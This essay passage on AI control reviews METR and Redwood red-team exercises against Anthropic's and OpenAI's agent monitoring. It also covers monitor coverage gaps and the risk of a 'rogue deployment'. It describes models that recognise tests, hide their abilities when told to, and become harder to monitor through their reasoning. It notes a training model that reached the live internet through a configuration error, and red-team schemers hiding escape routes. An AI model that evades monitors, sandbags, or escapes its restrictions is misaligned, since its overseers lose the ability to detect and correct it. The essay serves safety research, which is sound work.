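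Suppose this caution makes the 0.1% figure in the earlier illustration five times too high, so the true risk when the assumptions hold is 0.02%. The total risk then falls only from 2.09% to 2.02%. Caution helps much more when it removes an assumption altogether. A company whose safeguards passed against an AI that knew all about them no longer has to assume that the real AI is ignorant of them, which raises the 90% chance that its assumptions hold. But no assumption about the AI's cunning can protect a company whose staff ignore alarms or whose monitors are off.

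Shlegeris thinks about half of control research should make these assumptions. He has become less keen on them because much of their appeal was that they would make safety arguments easy for outsiders to judge, and he doubts that AI companies will make such arguments. If developers build AI that surpasses people within five years of his writing, he thinks it more likely than not that no leading company will have clear evidence that its plan would keep the risk of catastrophe below 1% a year.

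### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

A company's own safeguards may not meet the standard that control researchers use. In an exercise published by METR (2026), David Rein attacked part of Anthropic's monitoring and security. He found several new vulnerabilities, and suspected that the monitoring system had at least 5 to 20 basic vulnerabilities that agents could use. None of the vulnerabilities he found severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

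Rein thought Anthropic's monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a highly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but was much less likely to catch any particular attack. These two judgements are easy to confuse. For example, a monitor that catches one attack in five will almost certainly catch one eventually if the model keeps attacking, but on average four attacks will succeed first. METR notes that early successes could make later and more serious sabotage easier.

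The results were reassuring partly because the agents lacked skill. Rein gave AI models 32 ideas for attacks on Anthropic's safeguards, half good and half bad, and asked which were which. The best model got 59% right, or about 19 out of 32, and guessing would do at least as well roughly one time in five. A monitoring researcher who answered 12 of the questions got about 90% right. The models were also poor at carrying out attacks, even when Rein gave them an effective general approach.

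These tests are small, but they support the assumption that in early 2026 a human red team was more capable than the AIs it stood in for. They provide little evidence about later models. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it judged able to find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Rein was less reassured by the reason the agents did so badly, which was that they knew very little about how Anthropic monitored them. He wrote that a substantial part of his confidence relied on "security by obscurity", and he expected that misaligned agents with full knowledge of the system could get away with critical attacks.

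This is the opposite of Kerckhoffs's principle. Anthropic's safeguards would probably have failed a test that gave the AI all the knowledge Shlegeris assumes. So the reply that control research leans towards caution is true of the research but not of a company that relies on its agents' ignorance. Companies also have a reason to teach their agents about the company's own software, since this makes the agents more useful.

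METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) took the results into account when it assessed agents inside AI companies. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission.

### Finding faults as well as certifying

METR's exercise also supports the reply that control evaluations are useful even if nobody trusts them as proof of safety. In less than 24 hours, Anthropic fixed one of the faults Rein found, and it had patched others by the time METR published its first account. The exercise produced examples of hidden attacks that Anthropic can use to improve its monitors. These benefits don't depend on whether 300 clean trials justify any particular estimate of risk.

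A company that has fixed every fault its red team found hasn't shown that none remain. It can roughly estimate how many remain by having two red teams work separately. Suppose one finds ten faults, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's faults, so it may have found about 40% of all faults. Its eight faults would then imply a total of about 20, of which the two teams have found 14 and missed six. If some faults are easier to find than others, both teams will tend to find the same ones and the estimate will be too low.

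Using a test to guide repairs can also make passing it weaker evidence that the safeguards work. Suppose bad safeguards have a 20% chance of passing a test by luck. If a company responds to each failure with a change that doesn't help and then tries again, it has a 67% chance of passing within five attempts. Someone who hears only about the pass will be much too confident in the safeguards. The company can avoid this by publishing the failures too, or by reserving some tests for a final check.

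*The changing north star of AI control*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, raises a similar worry about the whole field. Control researchers often compare safeguards by how much safety they provide at each level of usefulness. The post's author spent three months combining safeguards to improve a score of this kind, and came to fear that the score was only loosely related to how quickly a company could catch a scheming model in use. The post compares this score to one that researchers studying the internal workings of AI had pursued for years without understanding the models much better.

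The post recommends concentrating on how long a misbehaving model has before people detect and remove it. It says that after an alarm, a company may spend weeks on investigation, escalation and legal review before withdrawing the model, which continues to act in the meantime. Two companies' safeguards could get the same score in a control evaluation even if one company would stop the model in minutes and the other would take weeks.

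This is a fair criticism of treating the score as the goal. But if a company didn't measure how often its safeguards miss an attack, it wouldn't know how many alarms it should have received, and responding faster to alarms wouldn't help with attacks that never raised one.

### Is the monitor on, and does anyone respond?

Two days after a security alert exposed the agents behind the July attack, Rein began a similar exercise at OpenAI with Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research. They had access to the company's code and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They mainly wanted to estimate how much of its internal agents' work OpenAI monitored, and to find out whether the agents could disable or subvert the monitoring.

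They again found new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

The monitoring also had gaps when nobody was attacking it. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, reports that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that used OpenAI's stronger models through another internal route, the estimate was 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* gave this second estimate for internal agent traffic from the stronger models without saying that it covered only one route. A brief public account of a test can therefore make safeguards look worse than they are, as well as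 better.

A monitor's coverage limits how many attacks it can catch. If a monitor catches 99% of the attacks it sees but sees only 75% of the agents' work, it will catch about 74% of attacks spread evenly over all the agents' work. A control evaluation run only on monitored work would give a catch rate of 99%.

The exercise at OpenAI also shows how quickly results go out of date. Rein and Kaufman assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI says it has since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools. The current system is probably better than the one the evaluators tested, but outsiders have less evidence about it.

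There is some evidence that OpenAI's staff now act on alarms. In September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI had responded far more slowly in May and July. But one quick response in a company on high alert doesn't show how staff will behave after months of false alarms, and stopping a training run is easier than withdrawing a model that millions of people use.

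OpenAI has also proposed that training pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This would protect against an absent or overloaded employee, but not one who dismisses a real alarm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, so a company under pressure would have a reason to cut it back after passing an evaluation.

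### AIs that recognise tests

AIs can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released in September 2025, describes cases in which the model told its evaluators that it thought they were testing it. Good behaviour in a test that the AI recognises is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Control evaluations avoid part of this problem, because the red team makes the AI attack on purpose. But the AI could still pretend to be less capable than it is. If an AI would succeed in 5% of its attacks when it really tried, but it really tries in only one trial out of five, the red team will measure a success rate of 1%.

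Shlegeris's remedy is to train the AI on the attack until it does as well as it can, but the amount of training is hard to get exactly right. Too little may leave some of the AI's ability hidden, while too much may teach it new skills and lead the company to overestimate the danger.

A result in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra makes this concern more pressing. When OpenAI told the model to underperform in evaluations, it could do so without its monitors detecting it. This shows that Astra can hide its abilities on request. It is not evidence that Astra does so unprompted, or that the training Shlegeris recommends would fail to reveal those abilities.

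Hidden ability is a greater problem if AIs also make up the red team. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet or break out of their restrictions. This makes it more plausible that the red team is as able as the AI, since they may be the same model, but it also requires assuming that the model is really trying. A schemer in the red team could find a way out, remember it, and report that it had found none, or it could leave a weakness for its successors. People can check for this by planting faults and counting how many the models report, although a schemer might report the planted faults and not others.

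OpenAI recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests and set limits beyond which work must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The easiest way to tell whether a model has recognised a test is to read its reasoning, but a model that recognises tests without writing this down would appear to have stayed within the limit.

### AI reasoning is becoming harder to monitor

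OpenAI's monitors rely on models' written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI reported testing whether 13 models could follow simple instructions about this reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Across more than 13,000 tasks, the models mostly failed. Bishop (2026), in *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking*, called this a win for safety, since a model that cannot control its written reasoning will have trouble hiding its plans.

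Six months later, OpenAI found that Astra had much more control over its own reasoning text. Astra scored 60.9% on OpenAI's measure of this ability, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. A safety argument that relied on the March result would have lost much of its support by then, even if the company's safeguards had not changed.

OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. The company says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. But the model's system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decline in monitorability on OpenAI's standard tests, so the problem is not limited to tests with that instruction. The system card calls the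 overall decline "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

Part of the worry is that Astra can process information repeatedly inside the model before it writes anything, a technique called recurrent depth or a looped transformer. In his essay on conservative assumptions, Shlegeris had written that opaque internal reasoning of this general kind didn't yet work very well and would be "particularly unfortunate for safety" if it did. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further, until people could not read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

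OpenAI says that Astra is nevertheless better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This could mean that it misbehaved half as often. But

number of flags = amount of misbehaviour × share that the monitor notices

The flags would also fall by half if Astra had not improved but the monitor noticed only half as large a share of its misbehaviour. Astra did better in other tests of whether it respects security limits, so at least some of the improvement is probably real. The number of flags alone cannot show how much, because OpenAI found that both alignment and the difficulty of monitoring had changed.

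OpenAI's monitoring system examines a model's written reasoning, signals inside the model, and the actions the model takes with tools. An agent that breaks into another company's systems has to take actions that a monitor can examine, even if its written reasoning doesn't mention the break-in. Written reasoning matters more when the harmful act looks like ordinary work, such as an experiment designed to give the wrong answer.

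In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology in December, Verma (2026) argues that companies quickly locked down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AIs can do. She thinks people must be able to see something before they can contain or control it.

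The September incident is partly evidence against her argument, since containment failed and detection worked within minutes. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model was trying to hide from people. The Astra results support her argument about models that are trying to hide, and so does the AI Security Institute's similar finding about AI systems in general.

OpenAI seems to accept that its ability to monitor models may limit how capable it can safely make them. At the start of December, it proposed shared limits on AI capability that companies could exceed only after showing they had adequate safeguards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the conditions for passing the first limit would focus on whether people can monitor the models, because OpenAI finds monitoring harder as models become more capable. The proposal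 doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits.

### Safety cases and their critics

If so much depends on assumptions, a company can at least be required to write them down, which is the purpose of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to companies at the forefront of AI and says they should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

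In a safety case for control, the company would include the red team's results as one piece of evidence. It would also have to explain why the red team was good enough, why it trusts its monitors, and what happens after an alarm. An outsider could accept the results and still reject the conclusion because, for instance, a quarter of the agents' work was not monitored.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says companies should have to produce structured safety documents, called safety cases, before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take this into account.

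OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Its guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not later use of the model inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that they were among the new requirements slowing its releases.

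Older industries have learned that a safety case can produce false confidence. In 2006, a Nimrod surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before. The official inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a matter of paperwork.

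Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, sees a more general danger of confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She thinks engineers should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe.

Control evaluations partly answer Leveson's criticism, because a red team succeeds by breaking the safeguards. But the bias can return when the company interprets the results. It has to decide whether an attack was realistic, whether a newly discovered fault matters and when the red team has done enough, and if it wants to release the model, it has a reason to decide in its own favour. A long period without a disaster could also reassure an AI company, much as 30 years of flying reassured the people responsible for the Nimrod. But a schemer might behave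 well for as long as it expected an attack to fail.

Redwood's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case* acknowledges that companies could waste their time writing safety cases, which it compares to "polishing brass on the Titanic". But writing one showed its author how much their earlier confidence in control had depended on details nobody had examined. The post recommends that at least one person at every leading company and relevant government body work through such a case in detail or collaborate closely with someone who does. On this view, a safety case may be more useful to the people who write it than to a regulator who receives it.

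Independent reviewers can counter a company's bias if they see enough of the evidence. METR's *Updates* lists reviews in October and November 2026 of the parts of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment and automated research. Governments may be getting less time for such work. An opinion article in The New Indian Express, *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, says the AI Security Institute's time for testing models before release has reportedly shrunk from five weeks to five days.

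Reviewers' findings may also stay private. Rein and Kaufman gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed. METR and Redwood expect more transparency from later exercises. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports their stated standard that monitoring must "withstand deliberate, strategic, and sustained attacks" from a company's own agents. The public summary gives outsiders good reason to think that OpenAI's monitoring did not meet this standard in July, but too little information to judge whether the repaired system does.
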